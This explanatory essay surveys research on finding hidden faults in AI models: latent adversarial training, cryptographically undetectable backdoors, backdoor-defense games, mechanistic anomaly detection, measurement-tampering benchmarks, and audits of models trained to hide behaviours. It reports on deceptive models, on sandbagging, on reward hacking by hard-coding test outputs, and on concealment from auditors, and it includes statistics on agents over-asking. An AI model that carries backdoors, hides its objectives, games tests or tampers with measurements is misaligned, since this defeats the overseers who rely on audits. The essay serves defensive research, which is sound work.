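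A model that fails at random is easier to deal with, because the statistics of clean tests apply as long as the model can't tell testing from deployment.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training uses neither the description nor the overseer. The adversary directly changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a network to the next. It can trigger the fault in the email model without the factors of RSA-2048 by changing the activations that record whether the factors have appeared.

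Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested whether this protects models against failures for which the designers have no examples. They split a model into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an answer. If y is the right answer and L measures how wrong the model is, training solves

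min over the model's parameters of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner optimisation looks for the change δ that does the most damage within the size limit ε. The outer optimisation adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives the right answer despite that change. The two alternate, and both use gradients, which are easier to apply to a language model's activations than to its input words because activations can change by tiny amounts.

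The limit is necessary because an adversary that can set activations freely will always win. Casper and colleagues credit a 2022 proposal by Adam Jermyn, who gives the example of training a model never to output the word "kill". An adversary could make the model output it by changing the activations in the last layer, and the model would learn nothing useful. Jermyn suggested keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change only a fraction of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Casper and colleagues limit the total size of the changes. They also keep every changed activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of inputs, so that the attack is less likely to end up in an irrelevant region of activation space.

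The adversary may create activations that no input could cause. Suppose a layer receives a number x and outputs the pair (x, 2x). Inputs can produce (1, 2) or (1.5, 3), but never (1, 3), which an adversary can reach by adding 1 to the second number of (1, 2). The method is a relaxation because it allows such activations. The adversary can simulate the effect of an input that it can't find, but the model is also trained against some situations that can never arise.

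Casper and colleagues say that attacks on activations are a relaxation of attacks on inputs, but this is only true if ε, the limit on how much the activations can change, is large enough. A real trigger might change the activations by much more than ε, and the model would then have no training against it. But if the limit is large, the change can alter what the right answer is. If the adversary makes the activations for an American tank identical to those for a Soviet one, the later layers cannot tell the two apart, and training them to answer "American" would make them wrong about real Soviet tanks. If the system may abstain, it might be better to train it to ask whenever its activations look tampered with, but that could reduce coverage.

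### What happened when researchers tried it

Casper and colleagues first planted trojans in their models. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The researchers then trained the models further on clean data, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For the language models, ordinary adversarial training attacked the embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer. None of the methods used the triggers or attacks that would appear in the tests.

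For image classification, they tested a ResNet against eight trojans and 18 types of attack from Kang and colleagues' collection. Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures. For the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch, it improved a combined measure of the two by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For trojans triggered by a natural feature of the picture, the difference was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most of the classifiers that received it less robust to the unseen attacks.

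The advantage was much smaller on Redwood Research's injury data. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise injuries and tested it on the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. Latent adversarial training improved the same measure by about 1% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for those attacks and for trojans.

The last experiments tested three methods for removing eight trojans from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Latent adversarial training worked better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another, even though the trojans were the same. With some settings, all three methods strengthened a trojan, and someone who didn't know about the trojan could not have noticed this.

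The results depended heavily on which layer the adversary attacked. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and chose ones that gave good accuracy and robustness. If they measured robustness with the withheld attacks, those attacks influenced the training, and a designer facing unknown failures couldn't choose layers the same way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less predictable and takes more effort to set up than ordinary adversarial training, and that the size limit is hard to choose in a principled way.

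Later work mostly targets a particular kind of failure. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) introduced a targeted version in which the adversary pushes a language model towards a specific harmful reply and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one such run. The adversary attacked the embeddings and three later layers, with 16 steps per attack and the size of each change limited to 6.0. It tried to make the harmless reply less likely and the harmful one more likely.

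Targeting makes the attack stronger, but the designers have to know which failure they want to prevent. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) avoids this requirement by training on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mentions a harmful request. The adversary tries to make the model respond out of character, and training teaches the model to resist. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements. Harmful requests are then a good test for unforeseen failures, because training included no requests of that kind. But the method relies on a link between personality and harmful behaviour, and behaviour set off by a narrow trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, might have no link to personality.

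Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier methods cover too few kinds of failure, because each attack uses a single change and tends to produce a single kind of harmful reply. Their adversary searches for several changes at once. It adds each one at an early layer and measures the average shift it causes at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. The adversary uses these average shifts as the columns of a matrix C and maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

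The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and differ from one another. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 6 if they are at right angles, but about 4.2 if they are identical. Because each shift is an average over many requests, it is large only if the change affects those requests in a similar way. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the changes, while its replies to harmless requests stay close to the original model's.

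Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They report that their adversary produced more varied harmful replies and that the trained models resisted jailbreaks better without refusing too many harmless requests. All seven kinds predate the defence, so they are not adaptive attacks in Athalye and colleagues' sense. An attacker who knew about the training might look for prompts whose effects differ from all the changes the adversary tried.

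These experiments teach models to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from noticing ambiguity. A request for instructions to build a weapon is usually clear, and the model only has to keep refusing it. To train ambiguity detection this way, designers would need ambiguous inputs for which the right response is to ask for clarification, and an adversary that pushes the model to answer confidently. This could make the model ask more reliably about ambiguities the designers already know about, but it is unclear whether the improvement would extend to ambiguities they don't know about.

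This training could also make models harder to understand. A commenter on Jermyn's proposal asked why it wouldn't favour models whose internal workings are effectively encrypted, since an adversary couldn't easily find anything to change in them. Someone replied that a model usually has no knowledge of its activations or control over them. That answers the worry that a model would hide its workings on purpose, but training could favour encrypted models even if they didn't intend to hide anything.

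### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the RSA-2048 example, the trigger was impossible to produce, but anyone who could read the model could easily see the fault. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a fault can be hidden from far more powerful testers. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

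One theorem covers testers who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the model. A company can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered classifier's answer differs from the original's. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help a tester make new ones.

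The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. "Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every input.

The other theorems are about testers who can see everything, including the model's weights and training data. Here the company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient tester can tell the result from an honestly trained classifier. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are hard, and they cover only certain simple models, including networks with one hidden layer and random features. They don't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

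A perfect score on a test that searches for failures cannot rule out a backdoor. Two classifiers can get the same score from every efficient search even though one has no backdoor and the other fails whenever the holder of the key wants it to. This also applies to detectors, which are classifiers that answer "flag" or "don't flag". A report of such a score therefore needs to state whether anyone with a motive to hide a fault could have tampered with the training. The theorems don't show that these backdoors arise by accident, so backdoors are a much greater concern when the model comes from an untrusted supplier.

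Relaxation can avoid the limit proved for testers who see only a model's answers. An adversary that can read the model might find the part that checks signatures and propose the description "the input carries a valid signature", even if it can't produce one. But relaxation can't avoid the limits proved for testers who see everything. If no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, then any efficient adversary, whether it proposes descriptions or changes activations, must give both almost the same score on average. An overseer relying on those scores would have to approve both models or reject both.

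Goldwasser and colleagues show that an undetectable backdoor based on signatures can survive further training by gradient descent. They leave open whether such training would remove the backdoors hidden from testers who see everything. They also consider adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows how large the triggering changes are. But a company that knew about the noise could design the backdoor to withstand it.

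A more promising approach is to restrict which models people accept. If the bank supplied the random numbers for training and could verify that the company had used them correctly, the company couldn't tamper with them, but checking the training would be expensive. Another way might be to use certified detectors like those of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Where their proof holds, no backdoor that relies on a small change to a picture can exist. This is a narrow example of what Hubinger's last condition requires, a good model that can be shown to be good.

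## Can planted failures show whether a detector or a search works?

Even when nobody can prove that a model is good, testers can measure how often their methods miss a planted fault. One group puts a fault into a model, and a second group looks for it without knowing what it is. The first group counts how often the second succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues checked attacks on image classifiers in much the same way.

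A clean result from an ordinary search can't show what share of faults the search finds, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of containing a hidden fault, and a search that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the search finds 80% of planted faults, the chance that the model has a hidden fault falls to about 17%. If it finds only 22%, the chance is still about 44%. Both figures assume that a real fault is as easy to find as a planted one.

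Planted faults can test whether an auditor can find out what is wrong with a model, or whether a detector, given one input at a time, can recognise the inputs that trigger the fault. The detector's task should be much easier.

### Auditing a model with a secret

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests with human auditors. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. In the other test, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from the models' replies alone.

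Three successes out of four is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't try again once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

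The agent, which runs on a small Claude model, questions the target and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language model judges any guess to be right. Each combination of target and tools gets 16 runs.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat interface. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

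But the results depended heavily on how the fault had been trained into the model and concealed. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the weaker method of concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained with conversations and the stronger method. The best tool scored 86.6% on the easier group, while on the harder group no tool beat the chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing the best tool only on the easier group would have made the problem look nearly solved.

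A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads the target's internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool, meant to make the target more honest, often made it admit to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. It therefore makes sense to test the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the evidence.

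All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. The agent also gets ten guesses per model, which makes success easier. It might do well on this test and still raise many false alarms for a developer whose models are mostly fine. Adding some unaltered models would help, although Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original model has quirks of its own, which complicate the scoring.

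### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the detector's task as a formal game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from some set of classifiers.
2. Chance picks one input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered classifier f* from the same set. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
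4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which pair it is.

The defender can read the whole classifier and run it on other inputs. The defender may also have the trigger, unlike the bank, which had to judge a loan classifier without seeing its trigger.

The game depends on the order of the first three steps. Suppose every classifier in the set outputs "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs "yes" on the trigger and an f* that outputs "yes" on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a classifier with one random "yes" and an unrelated input, and could only guess.

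When the trigger is random and time is unlimited, the defender can label a random sample of inputs with the classifier he was given and train a new classifier on those labels. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, the sample has at least an 80% chance of including none of the answers the attacker changed, in which case the new classifier probably gives the answer that f would have given. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most of the new classifiers disagree with the original classifier's answer.

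If d is the VC dimension of the set, the best possible defender is wrong with probability about dε, ignoring constants. With d = 100, that is 1 in 10,000 when ε is 1 in a million, but it reaches 1 when ε is 1 in 100, so there is no guarantee.

Rarity therefore helps this defender, even though it hurts a red team. To create a very rare failure, the attacker has to choose a strange classifier that new classifiers trained on its ordinary answers won't reproduce.

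This defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the set of classifiers from random examples. At least in a standard theoretical model, some sets can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss for the set of all reasonably small circuits, which can represent almost any practical program. That proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, including that one can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently work out how it operates.

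Their most practical example is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. If all inputs are equally likely, each question halves the share of inputs that continue along a branch, so an attacker usually needs a very long branch to change the answer on very few inputs.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 branches and the attacker may change fewer than one answer in 2⁶⁰. The branches that the trigger follows in the original and altered trees must then have more than 60 questions in total, so at least one has more than 30. A random input has less than a one in a million chance of following a branch of 30 or more questions in the original tree. The long branch is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender can flag any input that takes 30 questions or more without training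 anything or running the tree on any other input.

### The usual answer for an unusual reason

The tree defence examines how the classifier reached its answer and ignores whether the input looks strange. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do the same for neural networks by flagging outputs that the model produced for a different internal reason than in training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In training, whenever the cameras show the diamond, it is really there. Later, the model predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond after a robber replaces the real one with a fake. The predicted pictures look ordinary, so a detector that checks them for novelty flags nothing. But the model now predicts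 a diamond on camera for a new reason, which is that it predicts the robber will leave a fake.

This is closer to the safety concern than novelty is, because it can exclude unusual inputs that the model handles normally, such as the house cat on a fishing boat.

But the method would miss a basic kind of inductive ambiguity. A tank classifier that measures only brightness labels a bright American tank "Soviet" for the same reason it labelled every training photograph, so there is no anomaly to detect. The method works only if the model represents the difference internally, as the diamond model does when it predicts the robbery, so the method can't replace a detector that considers other rules the model might have learned.

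A similar objection applies to a deceptive model. If it behaves well in training only to gain power later, its reason for behaving well may be the same as its reason for misbehaving. ARC hopes that a finer description would separate the two cases. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, the answers vary because of its strategy. This seems plausible, but it depends on a precise notion of a "reason", which ARC said it didn't yet have.

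### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds datasets based on the diamond story. Measurement tampering means making several measurements show a good result that didn't happen. In the simplest dataset, short Python programs add objects to a "vault" and remove them. Three measurements record the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two measurements.

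Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some are fake. "The diamond is there" and "all three measurements show that it is there" both fit the trusted part, but they give different answers on the fakes, so every successful fake is an ambiguous input. The detector's score is its AUROC for telling real successes from fake ones.

| Dataset | What the detector must decide | Training examples | Result |
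|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Is the diamond still in the vault? | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story really make its profit? | 3,825 | The best technique helped but was far from perfect |
| Text | Does the text meet a stated condition? | 5,313 | The best technique helped somewhat |
| Programs | Is the program correct, or does it only pass its tests? | 113,560 | No technique beat the simple baselines |

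One of the more successful techniques uses examples of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise such disagreements, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This works if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations. The text and program datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which may be why the techniques did worse on them.

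Another likely cause of the failure on programs is that the model was bad at predicting the test results. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements, so it may not have known which programs were wrong.

Roger and colleagues themselves put the fakes in the data instead of training an AI to tamper. Testing a detector on these datasets can therefore show whether it separates real successes from these fakes, but not whether it would work against a system that had learned to avoid it.

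### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, planted faults in the models themselves. They trained language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule, such as a crude shortcut for addition, when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned what was normal from easy questions that mentioned Alice, and then had to pick out the ones that mentioned Bob from a mix of hard questions with either name.

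The first results had an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a harder version that gives each character many names and tests the detector on new ones. The original method did significantly worse on it. Better methods averaged 0.87 when they scored each input as it arrived, and 0.94 when they could first use the whole unlabelled test set. The 0.87 figure is more relevant if the first failure could be catastrophic.

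Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) repeated the tests on a second model in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They left out cases where a model hadn't learned to treat the two characters differently. On the remaining tasks, the best detector that could study the test set averaged 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average over detectors for some of the tasks.

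| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A detector that looked good on city populations with Mistral would have been useless on the same task with Llama. Llama generally distinguished the characters less sharply, which explains part of the drop in detection performance. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that Llama still showed the planted behaviour even where detection worked poorly, and describes the results as discouraging.

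It is also unclear how far these detectors identified the reasons for a model's answers. Most measured how unusual the model's activations were compared with those on trusted questions, which is novelty detection applied to the model's internals. EleutherAI also developed methods that estimate how much each part of the model contributes to an answer. According to its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently beat the methods that used only activations.

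The best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers, and 0.93 where they would give the same answer. Flagging Bob in both cases is right if the aim is to catch a different internal process, but a detector meant to ask only when necessary shouldn't flag him when both rules give the same answer.

Detectors of this kind generally do much worse on faults designed to evade them. Neither EleutherAI nor Roger and colleagues tested theirs on such faults.

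### From planted faults to natural ones

Suppose testers find 20 of 40 planted faults and 5 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were probably about 10 natural faults, and the testers missed 5. If natural faults are half as easy to find, there were about 20, and the testers missed 15. The estimate depends on how easy natural faults are to find compared with planted ones, which nobody can check directly because the natural faults that matter most for the comparison are the ones nobody found.

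Many planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Their best tool also did much better on models trained with documents, probably because a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour will sometimes repeat them when asked to continue a text. A model whose fault arose naturally would have no such descriptions to repeat.

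Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambled programs in their impossibility proof are unlikely to arise in ordinary training, although they think a trained network could well be hard to read in a less formal sense. A detector that misses a fault hidden with cryptography might still catch most natural ones.

A more basic difficulty is that a planted fault may not resemble a natural one. In the formal game, retraining exposes the fault because the trigger is random, so a new classifier is unlikely to share it. A natural fault comes from the training data and the design of the model, so retraining may reproduce it. If training on the tank photographs favours the brightness rule, every new classifier may learn that rule too, and they would then all vote for the same wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about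 models that learn to be deceptive. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, but have few examples of them.

One reply is that developers looking for a natural fault have more information than the defender in the game, because they have the training data and can inspect the model at every stage. Christiano and colleagues suggest new versions of the game that give the defender some of this information. These versions would be a fairer test of what a developer could do, but not of what a customer could do with a model from an untrusted supplier.

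Sheshadri and colleagues plant faults in many different ways, since nobody knows which way best resembles the faults of future models. This can't prove that any of these ways is realistic, but it can expose a method that relies on faults being planted in one particular way. If a tool succeeds 87% of the time on one group and barely helps on another, its success probably depends on how the testers planted the faults.

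Planted faults also seem more useful for ruling out a method than for approving one. If an auditor misses planted faults that are easier to find than natural ones, its clean reports are little evidence that there are no faults. Finding all the planted faults is a necessary test, but an auditor that passes it might still miss natural ones.

ARC also suggests avoiding planted faults and using differences that already exist in ordinary models. A language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model lacks the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector that had seen only the first kind of mistake should flag the second. This is much closer to a natural fault than Bob's arithmetic. But to score the detector, testers have to know what caused each mistake, and they know that most reliably when they planted the cause themselves.

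## What would a benchmark for adversarial ambiguity identification need?

Testers can plant ambiguities as well as faults by building a training set that several rules fit equally well. They then know which new inputs the data leave ambiguous and can check whether a system asks about them. Researchers have built such training sets, but nobody seems to have combined them with attackers who search for ambiguous inputs that a system fails to ask about. The benchmark design here is therefore a proposal. Published work supports parts of it, but the requirements, the scoring rules and the tank examples are inferences or inventions.

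### Knowing which inputs are ambiguous

The organisers start with a list of rules, such as "judge by the hull" and "judge by the paint", and keep only training examples on which all the rules agree. An input is clear if all the rules give it the same label, and ambiguous otherwise.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built several datasets of this kind. In one, each input is a handwritten digit next to a photograph. Every training example in one class shows a zero and a car, and every one in the other class shows a one and a truck. A zero next to a truck is ambiguous, because the digit and the photograph indicate different classes. For another dataset, they used pictures of birds and kept only the training images that showed waterbirds against water or landbirds against land.

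The same method works for text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. The test cases are 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.

The pattern has to hold without exception in the data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of correct answers contain an irrelevant date. A model might still learn to rely on the date, but the other 10% show that a correct answer doesn't need one, so a system would have no reason to ask about it.

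One way to identify ambiguous inputs is to train several models on the same data and call an input ambiguous when they disagree. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) define ambiguity in roughly this way in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*. In their example, ten equally accurate models decide on university applications, and five accept an applicant called Mike while five reject him. They acknowledge that their scores are always relative to the chosen models and don't describe an absolute property of the data.

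Disagreement between models trained on the same data is good evidence that the data don't fully determine the answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. All were about 76% accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On average, two classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

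But agreement between models is poor evidence that an input is clear, because they may all have learned the same rule. Lee and colleagues trained two models independently on the altered bird pictures and used a few extra labels to choose the better one, which was only 36.0% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. They then trained one network with two outputs, which had to fit the training data but give statistically independent answers on unlabelled pictures. The better output was 82.4% accurate on the worst combination. The two independently trained models had probably both relied on the background, so a benchmark that used their disagreement as ground truth would have missed the ambiguity.

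### Lucky guesses count as failures

On an ambiguous input, the benchmark would count any answer given without first asking for clarification as a failure, even if the answer turned out to be right. Most benchmarks, by contrast, reward a correct answer however the system reached it.

Suppose two armies build identical training sets, but one intends the hull rule and the other the paint rule. A system trained on that data behaves the same way for both. If it labels a Soviet hull in American paint without asking, its answer is right for one army and wrong for the other. The system could not have learned from its training which army it was working for, so it deserves no credit for guessing correctly.

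Ordinary scoring can give a lot of credit for guessing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deletes information from instructions to AI agents and reports how often an agent succeeds at least once in three attempts. If an instruction has three equally plausible meanings and the agent picks one at random each time, it has a 70% chance of passing without asking anything. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents with incomplete instructions, also reports how often an agent succeeds on every attempt. The random guesser would succeed three times in a row only about 4% of the time. But an agent that always makes the same assumption will still pass every time if that assumption happens to be right.

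Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to what this benchmark needs. In their test of abstention, they count a single answer to an ambiguous question as a failure to abstain if it doesn't acknowledge the ambiguity, but they accept a reply that answers each interpretation separately. A benchmark for classifiers could likewise accept "Soviet by the hull, American by the paint", as long as a person chose between the two before anyone acted on the answer.

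This scoring is unfair if the system has other good evidence about what the operators want. A model that has read about tanks may know that armies care more about hulls than paint, and class names such as "Soviet" and "American" are a further hint. The organisers could call the classes "1" and "2" and choose rules so that general knowledge doesn't settle which one is intended. If they give the system instructions, the rules should fit those too.

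### What the attackers get

A threat model for the tank benchmark might let attackers submit any photograph of one whole tank, and give each of five teams 200 hours and a fixed amount of computing. Without a stated budget, "no commitments found" could mean an afternoon's work or a year's. The organisers should also publish when each team found each failure, because a system that fails in the first hour is much easier to attack than one that fails in the last, even if the teams find the same number of failures in both.

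The attackers should have the trained system itself, its code and its training data. An attacker who trains a separate copy may miss a weakness that depends on randomness in training. D'Amour and colleagues showed this mathematically for a simple network with one hidden layer of random features. They chose a small shift, the same for every input, to damage one network. It roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected an equally accurate network with different random features. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks on image classifiers often transfer between models, but a benchmark shouldn't depend on this.

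The same result is a reason to attack a defence again after every change, including a change to the threshold for asking. If the designers retrain a broken system with new random numbers, the old attacks may fail even though the new system is just as vulnerable to a different shift. A test that only replayed old attacks, as one might with the submissions to the bird and bicycle contest, would then show a false improvement. The attackers need a new budget each time, which makes the benchmark expensive, so the organisers would probably have to limit how often a team could enter.

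### Checking that an attack is ambiguous

If attackers build pictures with a program that records the hull, the paint and the light, a computer can apply the rules directly. If they submit photographs, human judges have to say what each one shows. Asking the judges which hull and paint they see is better than asking whether the picture is ambiguous, because the first question has a factual answer and the rules can then determine whether the picture is ambiguous. The judges should not know how the system responded, and the organisers should discard pictures on which the judges disagree.

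Some check is necessary because attempts to create ambiguity often fail. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a program that blends pictures from two classes. One of the resulting images is almost invalid, and most people would call another an ankle boot. Even a successful blend of a 0 and a 7 is ambiguous in a different way from the disguised tank. People can't tell which digit the blend shows. In the tank photograph, they can see exactly what is there but don't know which feature the operators care about.

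Pu and colleagues check their altered instructions by having agents attempt them. Of 233 candidates based on office tasks, they classified 15 as harmless because agents reliably worked out the missing information. Another 18 had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request to find all users.

These trials can show whether missing information matters to the agents, but relying on them alone would be risky in an adversarial benchmark. If all the agents shared an unjustified assumption that happened to be right, the instruction would look harmless, even though the benchmark should catch that assumption. In a study described in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), people sort tasks into answerable and not definitively answerable, and must explain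 the problem when they choose the second category. Asking judges for explanations would make careless decisions easier to spot.

### Limiting needless questions

The organisers also need to limit how often a system may ask about clear inputs, and the right limit depends on the use. A doctor may be happy to look at one scan in five, but a driver would soon switch off a car that asked about one junction in five.

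Agents differ greatly in how often they ask. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 97% of its runs on one set of 100 altered tasks, although they had classified 20 of those tasks as harmless. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both models have since been replaced, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but they show why a benchmark has to measure both unnecessary questions and failures to ask when needed.

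Changing the instructions can also alter the balance. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, compared with 186 under the original instructions. The improvement from being able to ask fell from 23.3 to 16.7 percentage points. The organisers should therefore use the same settings for clear inputs and attacks. Otherwise a designer could report coverage measured under permissive settings together with robustness measured under stricter ones.

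If the clear inputs all closely resemble the training data, a detector can do well by flagging anything unusual. Some should therefore be novel but unambiguous, such as a Soviet tank in its own paint on a beach, if the training photographs cover enough kinds of scenery to show that scenery doesn't matter.

Each attack should also be paired with a clear case that was edited in the same way. If an attacker repaints a Soviet tank with editing software, the organisers can use the same software to repaint another one in its original colours. A system that asks whenever it detects editing will then ask about both and use up its allowance. Redwood Research suspected that its injury classifier had similarly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. *AM-Bench* has a related design, which judges complete and incomplete versions of the same task by the same standard.

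### Every answer changes the test

As in KWIK learning, each answer can eliminate rules, so an input that was ambiguous may become clear, and asking about it would then be unnecessary. The organisers therefore need to update their list of remaining rules after each answer and judge the next input against that list.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. The correct label changes from "underspecified" to "answerable" at the turn that supplies the last essential detail, and optional details must not affect it. Human annotators check the label at every turn.

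In an adversarial version, the attacker would choose the order of the inputs, and could start with questions that eliminate only one rule each to see whether the system stopped asking too soon. The organisers would draw the true rule at random before each run, so that a designer couldn't build in a preference for rules about hulls over rules about paint. They would also need to reset the system between runs, or it would learn the answers to one team's attacks from another's.

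Lee and colleagues found that, for their pictures of digits and vehicles, a single label was enough to choose the better of two outputs if they picked an input on which the outputs strongly disagreed. A label for a random input often helped less because the outputs might already agree on it. A benchmark could also record how many questions a system needed before only one rule remained, and compare that number with the limits from KWIK learning.

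### What to keep from the designers

A designer who knew the list of rules could write a program that applied all of them and asked whenever they disagreed. The program would score perfectly without identifying any ambiguity itself. Designers should therefore submit a learning program, which the organisers train on data the designers have never seen. The designers could practise on older datasets with published rules.

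People who did not collect the training examples should write the withheld rules. Soares (2015) warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that important dimensions missing from a training set are likely to be missing from the tests too. For example, people who didn't think of animatronics when collecting examples of happy humans probably won't think of them when writing the test.

Attackers could help by proposing rules of their own. A team would submit an input with a rule that fits the whole training set but labels that input differently from an existing rule. A computer can check the fit, but judges would have to decide whether an operator could plausibly have meant the new rule. Otherwise, a team could pick a picture, write a rule that changes only its label, and declare it ambiguous.

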